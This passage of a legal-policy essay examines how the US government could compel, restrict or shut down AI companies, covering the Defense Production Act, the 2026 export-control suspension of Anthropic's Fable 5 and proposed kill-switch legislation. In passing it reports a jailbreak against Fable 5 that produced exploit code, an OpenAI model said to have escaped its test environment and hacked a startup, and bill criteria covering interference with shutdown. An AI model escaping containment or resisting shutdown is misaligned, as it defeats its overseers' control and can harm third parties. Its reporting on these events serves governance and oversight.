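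Willfully refusing a valid order is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine would be negligible for a large technology company, but the possibility of prison would matter more to its executives. The government can also ask a court to order compliance.

Under Section 707 of the act, in Title 50 of the U.S. Code, nobody is liable for damages or penalties that result "directly or indirectly" from complying with an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. The aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas relied on this protection when Eastern Air Lines sued it over some 90 jets that arrived late during the Vietnam War. A jury awarded the airline more than $24 million, but in 1976 a federal appeals court overturned the verdict and accepted that informal government requests for priority, as well as formal ratings, could excuse the delays.

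The protection does not give a company blanket immunity from lawsuits by people its product injures, and the government does not have to reimburse the company for what it pays them. In 1996, the Supreme Court rejected reimbursement claims from two makers of the herbicide Agent Orange. An AI company that supplied a model under a rated order could therefore still be sued over harm the model caused.

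### The COVID-19 orders

General Motors received the best-known order of the pandemic. On March 27, 2020, Donald Trump told HHS to use the Act on the company, which was already preparing to build ventilators with Ventec, a small medical manufacturer. In April, HHS signed a rated contract for 30,000 ventilators at $489.4 million, or about $16,300 each. General Motors had never sold a ventilator and might have refused on that ground. But it was willing to make them, so the case did not settle whether the government can force a company to make a product it has never sold.

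In early April Trump ordered officials to obtain N95 masks from 3M, and the administration asked the company to stop exporting American-made masks to Canada and Latin America. 3M objected publicly that health workers there depended on them. Within days the two sides agreed that 3M would bring 166.5 million masks into the United States over three months, mostly from its factories in China, and would continue the exports. The company could bargain even in a severe shortage, partly because it controlled foreign supplies that the government also needed.

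Between March 2020 and September 2021, agencies used Title I at least 73 times to respond to the pandemic, according to a Government Accountability Office count that Neenan and Nicastro cite. These orders sometimes disrupted supplies for other customers. In December 2020 the drug company Horizon Therapeutics warned of a shortage of Tepezza, its treatment for thyroid eye disease, because the factory that made it had to give priority to COVID-19 vaccines. Patients had to wait until the following spring for normal supplies.

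### Allocation

Title I also lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he or she considers necessary for national defense. The government can then divide a whole supply instead of giving one purchase priority. During the Korean War, officials rationed steel, copper and aluminum between military and civilian factories.

Commerce's rules describe three kinds of allocation order. A set-aside requires a company to reserve capacity for rated orders that have not yet arrived. A directive requires a company to take or refrain from a particular action. An allotment limits how much of a resource anyone may use for a particular purpose. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Mandatory acceptance of an allocation order* requires a company to comply with every such order as far as it can. Unlike the rules for rated orders, it does not list grounds on which a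 company may refuse.

To control the general distribution of a material, however, the president must find that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defense. The president must also find that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without disrupting the civilian market enough to cause appreciable hardship. Advanced chips would meet these conditions more easily than most goods.

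*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, who found that the government had barely used its allocation power since the Korean War. The power does support a standing arrangement under which airlines commit aircraft to the military for use in a crisis.

Neenan and Nicastro write that no president has made an allocation since the end of the Cold War, but their source is a government report that covers 2017. FEMA used the allocation power in April 2020 to issue a rule holding exports of respirators, surgical masks and gloves while it decided whether to keep them in the country. Rozenshtein also counts the redirection of vaccines and test kits to American use as allocation. These recent cases involved finished medical goods in a declared emergency, so they give little guidance on whether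 the government could limit how much computing power a company uses to train a model.

### A worked example with AI chips

Suppose a new pandemic begins and FEMA wants computing power for a program that designs vaccines. It places a DO-rated order with a cloud provider for 60 days' use of 30,000 AI chips. These figures are invented.

The provider has 100,000 chips, of which 5,000 are idle. The Defense Department rents 10,000 under an earlier DO-rated contract. An AI company rents 45,000 to train its next model, and other businesses rent 25,000. The provider uses the remaining 15,000 for its own models.

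Because the pandemic has already begun, FEMA can require the provider to answer within six hours. The provider sells computing time, so it cannot claim not to offer the service. It first assigns the 5,000 idle chips, since the rules require it to change its schedule only when it cannot otherwise meet the delivery date. It still needs 25,000 more, but it may not take them from the Defense Department's contract, which has the same rating and came first.

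That leaves 70,000 chips rented to unrated customers and 15,000 that the provider uses itself. The rules do not specify which unrated work must lose chips. A provider would probably protect its own models if it could. If it does, and spreads the shortfall evenly among its unrated customers, each loses about 36% of its chips.

| Use | Chips before the order | Chips during the order |
|---|---|---|
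| Idle | 5,000 | 0 |
| Defense Department, rated DO | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| AI company's training run | 45,000 | about 28,900 |
| Other businesses | 25,000 | about 16,100 |
| Provider's own models | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| FEMA's vaccine program, rated DO | 0 | 30,000 |

If training speed is proportional to the number of chips, the AI company does about 39 days' worth of work during the 60 days of the order, and its model is about 21 days late. If the provider takes all 25,000 chips from the AI company, the delay grows to about 33 days. But a large training run might not slow in proportion to the chips lost, and the company might have to stop it altogether and lose the full 60 days.

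The AI company could not expect damages from the provider because of section 707. It would have been better protected if its training run had been part of a rated defense contract that the provider had accepted first. Companies that sell to the military may therefore be safer in a crisis than those that refuse.

The provider can contest some parts of the order. It can insist on its normal price, though it may not charge the government more than it charges comparable customers. It can propose a later date if moving the work safely will take longer than FEMA allows. It can refuse any part of the order that asks for a custom model or secure facility it does not offer. It can also ask Commerce for a hardship exception, but must comply while it waits for an answer.

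It can also challenge the quantity. The rules forbid using a rated order to get more than the buyer needs, or to get it too early. If the vaccine program could use only 10,000 chips, FEMA could not order 30,000. For the same reason, an agency could not properly place a rated order just to keep chips away from an AI company whose model it feared. To restrain training through Title I, a government would need to use the allocation power, for instance by setting an allotment that capped the chips available for any one training run.

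### The reporting rule in Biden's AI order

President Biden first used the Act on frontier AI to obtain information, not to issue priority orders. On October 30, 2023, he signed Executive Order 14110 on the safety and use of AI. Section 4.2 of the order relied on section 705 of the Act, in Title VII, which lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" when necessary or appropriate to enforce or administer the Act.

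Commerce had long used this power to survey particular industries and find out what American factories could produce and where they depended on foreign suppliers. Companies must answer, and the penalties for refusing are similar to those under Title I. The Act requires an official to define the scope and purpose of an inquiry first, and the government must make sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data.

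Biden's order applied to companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models", meaning powerful general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Until Commerce wrote a more precise definition, the order used thresholds of computing power:

- Companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros).
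- For a model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower.
- Anyone who acquired or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its location and total power. A cluster counted if it sat in one data center, had network connections faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second for AI training.

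A cluster at the threshold of 10^20 operations per second, running at full capacity, would take about 12 days to reach the 10^26-operation threshold for general models. Training runs use only part of a cluster's theoretical capacity, and at 40% a run would take about 29 days. In 2023 such a cluster would have needed roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and no publicly known model had crossed the 10^26 threshold.

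Developers had to report their training plans, the physical and digital security around training, who owned and held the model weights, and how they protected the weights. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do something harmful. The order mentioned tests of whether a model made it easier to develop biological weapons, could find and exploit software flaws, or could copy itself. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) reported in January 2024 that the administration was putting the requirement into effect. That September, Commerce proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but never finalized it.

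Critics objected that the Act concerns production, and its text partly supports them. Section 705 allows the government to collect information to administer the Act, and nothing else in the Act deals with whether a product is dangerous to the public. In *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing*, the National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes and smaller government, objected that neither Congress nor the industry had agreed on what "safe, reliable, and effective" AI meant. It predicted that the order would make the executive branch a gatekeeper for the technology. It also doubted that the dangers were real, because no model could yet perform like a gold medalist at the Math Olympiad, a standard that models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached in July 2025.

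The objection also has a constitutional version. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect Congress to speak clearly when it gives the executive power over matters of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, have "no doubt" that the doctrine would apply to a system in which AI companies needed government approval, and conclude that it would need new legislation. A critic could make the same argument about a reporting rule meant as the first step toward approval.

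Defenders of the order could cite section 705, which lets the president decide what information to obtain. The definition of national defense now includes homeland security and critical infrastructure, both clearly connected to hacking and biological weapons. The government also meant to buy these models for defense work, so it had reason to ask whether American companies could supply reliable ones. Above all, the order did not stop anyone from training or releasing a model. A company met its obligation under section 4.2 by reporting its test results, even if they were alarming.

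The reply is strongest for the information about computing clusters and training plans, which resembles what Commerce already collected about other industries. It is weaker for the safety tests, which were mainly meant to warn the government about dangerous models and were less directly connected to defense production. A continuing duty to report also goes further than a single survey. Still, a court that accepted the broad modern definition of national defense would probably have had trouble striking down a reporting requirement. The major questions argument is much stronger against a licensing system than against a reporting requirement.

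Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, ending the reporting requirement before any court had decided the matter. The revocation did not change section 705, so a later president could send similar questions to AI companies without a new law, as long as Congress kept the section in force. Rozenshtein thinks Biden's use of the Act makes it harder for a company to argue that the Act does not cover AI at all. Biden's use gives much less support to an order telling a company what to build.

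### Voluntary agreements and a joint slowdown

Antitrust law makes it risky for AI companies to agree to slow down together, because competitors who agree to produce less can face lawsuits and, in serious cases, criminal charges. Courts treat some agreements to limit output as illegal regardless of the reason, but judge others, such as many professional standards, by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. It is unclear how they would treat a joint pause in training, and that uncertainty alone could discourage companies from discussing one.

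Section 708 of the Act, also in Title VII, offers a possible way around this. It lets the government sponsor a "voluntary agreement" among companies and gives the participants a defense against antitrust suits. According to the law firm White & Case (2020), the original 1950 version gave companies immunity for anything they did at the president's request under such an agreement. The present version is narrower and requires many more steps.

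The president must first find that conditions may directly threaten national defense or the programs that prepare for it. The official in charge must consult the two federal antitrust enforcers, the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), at least ten days before approaching the companies, and needs the Attorney General's approval to go ahead. Meetings to develop the agreement require at least seven days' public notice. Both enforcers take part, and someone must keep a full transcript. Outsiders can attend unless the official closes the meeting for reasons such as secrecy.

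The official then certifies that the agreement is necessary. The Attorney General must find that no arrangement less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the same purpose. An approved agreement lasts five years and can be renewed, but the government can end it at any time. If an event has damaged or destroyed critical infrastructure, the president can skip the early consultation with the Attorney General and the FTC.

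Even then, a company that is sued must prove that it acted within the agreement and followed the rules. The government must also have actively supervised the agreement. The company loses the defense if the other side shows that the company acted in order to break antitrust law. Unlike most of the Act, section 708 has no expiry date.

The government has recently become more interested in these agreements. FEMA sponsored one in August 2020 for the production and distribution of medical supplies. In 2025 Trump told the Energy Secretary to seek agreements among nuclear companies to secure the supply of reactor fuel. The Justice Department has since approved them, and a notice in the Federal Register (2026) proposed a revised version in April 2026.

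The Pentagon followed in June 2026, while trying to refill its munitions stockpiles after the war with Iran. *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act* (Roque, 2026) reports that Trump invoked section 708 in a June 11 memorandum. Michael Cadenazzi, the assistant secretary responsible for the defense industry, said the agreements would let suppliers discuss shortages and "essentially collude". He had been pushing for the idea for nine months.

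All of these agreements were meant to increase supply. An agreement among AI companies to delay training or release would restrict it, and nobody has tested whether section 708 allows that. The text requires only that an agreement "help provide for the national defense", not that it expand production, and a president could reasonably say that delaying a model capable of attacking power grids meets that standard. But the section's heading refers to preparedness programs and the expansion of production capacity and supply, and a court might infer from the rest of the Act that Congress had shortages in mind.

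The Attorney General's finding would be another obstacle, because a broad pause in training would greatly reduce competition and the government would have to explain why a milder measure would not work. It might more easily approve an agreement to run the same safety tests before release, to share information about dangerous capabilities, or to hold back models that failed an agreed test. These measures would also help outsiders judge more clearly whether the companies were protecting the public or their profits.

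An agreement could probably cover a limited slowdown if the president wanted one and the Attorney General supported it. The companies could not create this protection themselves, because the antitrust defense applies only to agreements that the president initiates. If a new administration ended the agreement, the companies could again face antitrust suits for anything they did together afterwards. The agreement would not bind an American company that declined to join, or any developer in China.

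## Could a president stop an AI model by order?

In June 2026 the Trump administration took two of Anthropic's AI models off the market for 18 days by sending the company a letter. A president can therefore interrupt the release of a model within hours, at least until a court intervenes. Stopping an American company from training a model inside the United States would be much harder, because no existing power clearly covers it.

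### The voluntary order of June 2

Ten days before the letter, Donald Trump signed an executive order that seemed to rule out anything of the kind. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to pick those partners. A May draft had allowed up to 90 days, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), and some in the industry had pushed for 14.

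The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorize a mandatory license or preclearance for developing or releasing a model. That sentence only stops officials from using the order itself as the basis for such a requirement. A separate clause preserves federal departments' existing powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department soon used one of them.

### The letter of June 12

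Anthropic had recently released Claude Fable 5, a model for the general public, and the closely related Mythos 5. On June 12, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to Bloomberg's account of the letter in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

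Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented one of Anthropic's customers in a lawsuit over the letter. The company switched off both models for everyone that evening and kept its other models running.

A rule about foreigners became a general shutdown because Anthropic did not know which of its users were foreign. An internet address shows roughly where someone is, but the rule depended on citizenship and permanent residence, so a French student in Boston needed a license while an American tourist in Paris did not. Anthropic would have had to check the passports or immigration papers of a very large number of people, which it could not do in an evening. A company that already verified its users' nationality could have kept serving its American customers, so the next order of this kind might have a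 smaller effect.

### Was the danger serious?

Most of what the public knows about the government's reasons comes from David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) summarizes his account. A company that both sides trusted, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks thought the jailbreak was serious enough to make a cyber weapon usable. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate.

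Anthropic gave a very different account in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic also said that the government had offered only verbal evidence, and that no company can yet make a model that resists every jailbreak, so applying the same standard to all frontier developers would halt nearly all their new releases.

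Later details gave each side some support. Spencer Fane reports that Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit the flaws, which is more worrying than finding them. But Anthropic found in its tests that two less capable models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and its own Claude Opus 4.8, could produce the same results. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

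Commerce has not published its evidence, and both Anthropic and Spencer Fane had an interest in playing down the danger. But if attackers could get the same help from models that remained on sale, removing Fable 5 did little to protect anyone. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies. Some observers suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic, which the Pentagon had already blacklisted in a separate dispute. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the letter.

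On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had evaluated every company's models against the same standard, what evidence it had of a military intelligence risk, and whether it had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first.

### How the restriction ended

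On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to approved American organizations and their foreign employees, and to let its own foreign employees use it again. Fable 5 remained unavailable until Lutnick withdrew the whole requirement on June 30, and customers regained access the next day.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a separate program that screens requests, to catch the technique Amazon had reported. It blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*. The Commerce Department's testing center examined the safeguards before the model returned. The classifier also blocks some harmless work, because an attacker's request to find a bug looks much like one from the person responsible for the software.

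According to the June 30 letter, Anthropic committed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter does not define a breach and gives Anthropic no right to a hearing or an appeal. The restriction lasted 18 days, but it gave the government continuing influence over how Anthropic releases its models.

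### OpenAI's limited release

OpenAI restricted its next model without being ordered to. On June 26 it gave a small group of partners access to GPT-5.6 Sol and held back the general release at the government's request, according to its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). It had shared the partners' names with the government. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026) reports that the government approved each of them. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from ordinary users and from the people who defend computer systems.

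The wider release began on July 9, after the administration approved it, according to Quartz (2026). A request had delayed OpenAI's model by about two weeks, nearly as long as the license requirement had kept Anthropic's offline. OpenAI may have agreed partly because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic, but it also wanted to help design the voluntary system. One advantage of an informal request for the government is that there is no order to challenge in court.

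### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, like the one Nvidia received in 2022. These letters are private and usually apply to a particular recipient or use. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce has sent them fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Commerce often follows them with a public rule. Anyone who willfully exports without a required license faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million, far heavier penalties than those under the Defense Production Act.

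Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The export regulations also let Commerce require a license when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that a model with strong hacking abilities could pose that risk. But Commerce had never used this ground to require a license for every foreigner in the world, and it is hard to see how a customer's employees in Canada would help Russian military intelligence.

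A second problem is whether Anthropic was exporting anything. Export law might apply to the model's weights, the answers it produces, or access to the running model.

A model's weights fit the law best because they are the technology itself. But they stay on the company's servers, so ordinary users never receive them. Controlling the weights would mainly affect foreign employees, and Rozenshtein notes that these could include researchers needed to fix the problem.

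The answers users receive might count as controlled "technology" if they contained information necessary to make or use something the regulations already restrict, such as software for cyberattacks. But the letter named the two models without identifying any type of answer or any restricted item.

Commerce therefore had to treat access as an export, which its own advisory opinions make difficult. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Companies have relied on those opinions ever since, and Commerce still had them on its website in June 2026. The House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought Commerce lacked that power.

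Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's best reply, which is that access to a model can reveal some of what its weights contain through distillation. This means asking a model a huge number of questions and using the answers to train another model, which Anthropic says Chinese developers have done to its models. The essay argues that the possibility of distillation should not make access an export, because the regulations don't treat ordinary software that way. Giving a foreigner in the United States a working program is not an export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

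The comparison is persuasive for a user who asks a few hundred ordinary questions but weaker for a laboratory that sends millions of queries to copy the model. Commerce might have been able to defend a license requirement aimed at such users. Rozenshtein finds the legal framework at least plausible on its face, while the Harvard essay calls it "novel and uncertain".

No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued on June 23. It dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). A future administration can therefore use the same legal theory. A short restriction is especially hard to challenge because it may end before a judge can rule.

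### Training inside the United States

Even on Commerce's broadest reading, an export needs a foreign destination or a foreign recipient. Lutnick's letter also covered "in-country" transfers, but the 2018 act defines such a transfer as a change of user or use within a foreign country, so the term doesn't cover use inside the United States.

If a company trained a model in Texas, employed only citizens and permanent residents on the project, and sold access only to Americans whose identity it had checked, it would not obviously need an export license. The act does allow some controls on what Americans do, wherever they are, but these concern support for particular weapons programs and for foreign military intelligence services. Training a general-purpose model does not clearly support either.

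The June letter did not stop Anthropic from training new models or its American employees from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This matters because some dangers that might follow a catastrophe do not depend on public release. A model could escape its developer's control during testing, or a thief could steal its weights.

Export law could still slow the work by keeping foreign researchers away from the model. The company would also lose its foreign customers, who help pay for the next training run. This pressure is strong, and a company might stop training to have the restrictions lifted, but a determined company could continue with a smaller staff.

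### Economic sanctions

IEEPA, the 1977 law on transactions with a foreign element, is the obvious alternative for cutting off foreign users. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already forbid Americans to provide certain cloud-based services there. A similar rule could bar an AI company from serving named countries, companies or people, and no one would have to decide whether access to a model is an export.

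IEEPA is poorly suited to shutting down a domestic AI model. Even when the threat is foreign, the president can act only on property or transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Government lawyers might argue that foreign shareholders, such as SoftBank of Japan with its large stake in OpenAI, give foreigners an interest in everything a company owns. But that argument would let the president control almost any big American corporation, and the Supreme Court has already refused to read the act as authorizing tariffs.

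IEEPA also has an exception that export law lacks. Since 1988 it has barred presidents from regulating the import or export of "informational materials" such as books, films and news. Two federal courts relied partly on this exception in 2020 when they blocked Trump's first attempt to ban the video app TikTok. Congress eventually had to pass a separate law to deal with the app.

An AI company could make the same argument about its model's answers, most of which are text, as Legion did in its complaint. The government can reasonably respond that the Treasury's rules protect materials that already exist, whereas a model writes its answer after the customer asks for it, which makes it look more like a consulting service. The courts have not decided which description fits, and the answer may depend on the use. An essay about medieval history seems closer to a book than working attack code does.

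### Closing a data center as a communications facility

Section 706 of the Communications Act looks more useful on paper because it does not require a foreign connection. After proclaiming a national emergency, the president may shut down radio stations and certain devices that emit electromagnetic radiation. The electronics in a data center emit some of this radiation.

The wording rules out most of this argument, because the device must be suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles. Congress added that language in 1951, when it feared that enemy bombers could find American cities by following radio signals. A court would have to ignore the phrase to conclude that the section covers a building full of AI chips, which is not a radio beacon.

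The section's wire communication provision, which allows the president to close "any facility or station for wire communication", is a better fit. The Communications Act defines wire communication broadly enough to include signals sent by cable, so the president could probably use the provision to cut the cables that connect a data center to its customers. But it requires a proclamation that a war or a threat of war exists, so a pandemic or an industrial accident would not be enough. Cutting the cables would also leave the machines running, so to stop a training run inside one building, the government would have to persuade a court that the whole data center is a communications facility.

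Closing a shared data center would also harm its other users. A cloud provider may run systems for hospitals, banks and government agencies in the same building as an AI company's. After an attack on the country's infrastructure, a president would have good reason to avoid shutting down more of it.

### Chips, power and the gold mines of 1942

The Defense Production Act's allocation power comes closest to covering AI training inside the United States, because it requires no foreign connection and does not depend on a model's release. The government could cap the chips or electricity available for any one training run, as the previous section explained. It has never used the power this way, but it once closed an entire industry under a very similar law.

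On October 8, 1942, the War Production Board, which managed American industry during the Second World War, issued Limitation Order L-208. The order gave most gold mines up to 60 days to stop digging ore, but exempted small ones. The country was short of copper and other metals needed for weapons. Gold had little military use, but gold mines employed experienced miners and used scarce machinery. The government hoped the miners would move to copper mines, but many took other work. The order stayed in force until the summer of 1945.

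The board relied on a wartime law that allowed the president to allocate scarce materials "upon such conditions" as seemed necessary for national defense. Congress used nearly the same words in the Defense Production Act eight years later. A president could argue that if the older law allowed the government to close gold mines, the current one allows it to stop training runs.

One weakness of this argument is that the board restricted gold mining to free miners and machinery for other work, not because it thought mining was dangerous. An order on AI would look similar if the government needed chips and electricity for vaccine research or for repairing a damaged power grid. If the real purpose were to prevent a dangerous model from existing, the president would be using a law about shortages to deal with a safety problem. Judges might accept this in the first weeks after a catastrophe, but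 would probably be more skeptical once the shortage had passed. The government would also find it harder to argue that a company with enough chips and its own gas turbines was draining scarce supplies.

The mine owners later sued for compensation under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. The Supreme Court rejected their claim in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) because the government had not occupied the mines or used their equipment. It had temporarily prevented the owners from making money, and the Court observed that war imposes much greater losses on other people without compensation. Justice John Marshall Harlan argued in dissent that the practical effect on the owners was the same as if the government had taken possession.

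The ruling would help a government that temporarily stopped a training run and left the chips and weights with the company. But the Court stressed that the country was fighting a world war, and courts today weigh several factors in such cases, including the size of the loss and what the owner could reasonably have expected. The mine owners could also dig up their gold later, while a frontier model can lose most of its commercial value within a year as competitors release better ones. Even a temporary order could therefore destroy much of an AI company's investment.

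### Proposals for a power to block releases

Two days before the government blocked Anthropic's models, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a legal power to block dangerous ones. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares frontier models to airplanes, which cannot carry passengers until the Federal Aviation Administration has certified them. He wants outside experts to test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Under his proposal, the government could stop or reverse a release if the tests revealed an unacceptable risk.

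The rules in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) would apply to a developer whose models need more than 10^25 operations to train, if the developer also earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. An agency could seek fines, a ban on further releases until the developer fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use.

The framework also offers several ways to restrain the agency. It might have to sue the company instead of issuing an order itself, though in an emergency it could impose temporary measures if a court later upheld them. It could act only on listed violations, including a finding of significant catastrophic risk in the company's own assessment or the outside evaluation. It would have to hold equally capable models to the same standard. The June letter would have failed most of these tests, since Lutnick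 published no findings and did not restrict comparable models.

OpenAI made its own proposal about a week earlier. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the main difference is that OpenAI's evaluator could not block a release. The institute adds that most of the institutions OpenAI's plan needs do not exist yet. Anthropic acknowledges a similar problem with its own plan, writing that independent evaluation of AI is still immature. Aviation regulators can rely on decades of crash investigations and agreed engineering standards, but AI testers cannot yet reliably predict what a model will do once millions of people use it. An agency would therefore sometimes block a safe model or approve a dangerous one.

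Another objection is that the rules would favor large companies, which can afford expensive testing more easily than their competitors. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted new accusations that Anthropic wanted rules to lock in its dominance. The thresholds would exempt most small companies but could discourage a growing one from crossing them. An administration might also use the power against companies it disliked. The dispute over Fable 5 makes that fear more credible, but it also weakens the case for leaving the law as it is, since the government blocked the model without any of the proposed safeguards.

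In July, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a narrower bill in the House, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (Lieu, 2026). An OpenAI model had just escaped from its test environment and hacked a startup, as DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reported. The bill would require the largest developers to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down. It would apply to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train, if the company earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

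The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown or a milder measure after a "covered incident". These include unintended behavior that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in damage, interference with a shutdown command, and a system's pursuit of goals its developer did not intend. A company that disobeyed would face a civil penalty of up to $20 million a day. It could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours and challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days, but asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order.

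These procedures are much clearer than those Anthropic faced in June. But the department could act only after an incident, so a test that revealed a danger would not be grounds for blocking a release. The incident that prompted the bill might not have counted, because the definition excludes events during structured testing. A lawyer could argue, however, that the OpenAI model was no longer in a controlled test once it had broken out.

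Supporters think shutdown controls would help the industry. In a statement published by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, compares them to the brakes that allow a car to go fast. The opposite view appears in a 2026 Washington Examiner headline, *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it*. One concern is that hospitals and utilities may come to depend on a model, so shutting it off suddenly could hurt people. The bill tells the department to consider that risk and whether to require a way to switch such users to a backup or an earlier version. An attacker who gained control of the shutdown mechanism could also cause the disruption deliberately.

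Congress may not pass either kind of law soon. State legislatures have tried more approaches, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that their most demanding bills made little progress while those close to existing industry practice became law. A federal law would also not reach foreign developers. China was moving closer to a model comparable to Mythos by the end of June, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), and Chinese companies were still publishing the weights of strong models. Nobody can recall those weights once people have copied them.

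Both proposals would also leave most training unrestricted. The remedies in Anthropic's framework target the release and use of models, and the Kill Switch Act does not apply to a system that a company keeps entirely to itself. Amodei accepts that stronger measures may become necessary, perhaps relatively soon, if AI systems come to resemble weapons-grade nuclear material more than airplanes.

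## Could the government commandeer an AI company?

In February 2026, four months before the Trump administration took Fable 5 offline, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to drop two limits on military use of its models. He threatened to compel the company under the Defense Production Act (DPA) if it refused. Anthropic refused, and the administration blacklisted it instead of invoking the DPA. Courts have ruled on the blacklisting, but none has decided whether the DPA can force an AI company to work on the government's terms.

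### The Pentagon's demand

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic also offered Claude Gov, a version for national security work. The Pentagon's terms allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision.

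In fall 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording into every contract for AI services, so the demand also applied to Anthropic's competitors.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each limit. He considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill the wrong people. He argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. A promise to stay within the law would therefore have done little to reassure him.

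The Pentagon's main objection was that a private supplier should not decide how the military fights. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic had suggested in December that officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception. Michael thought this would give Anthropic a role in approving operations. He was also alarmed that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports linked the exchange to the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

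Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the new terms. Otherwise, he said, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government and its partners. Hegseth said he might instead use the DPA to declare the company essential to national security and make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

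### The ban and the blacklist

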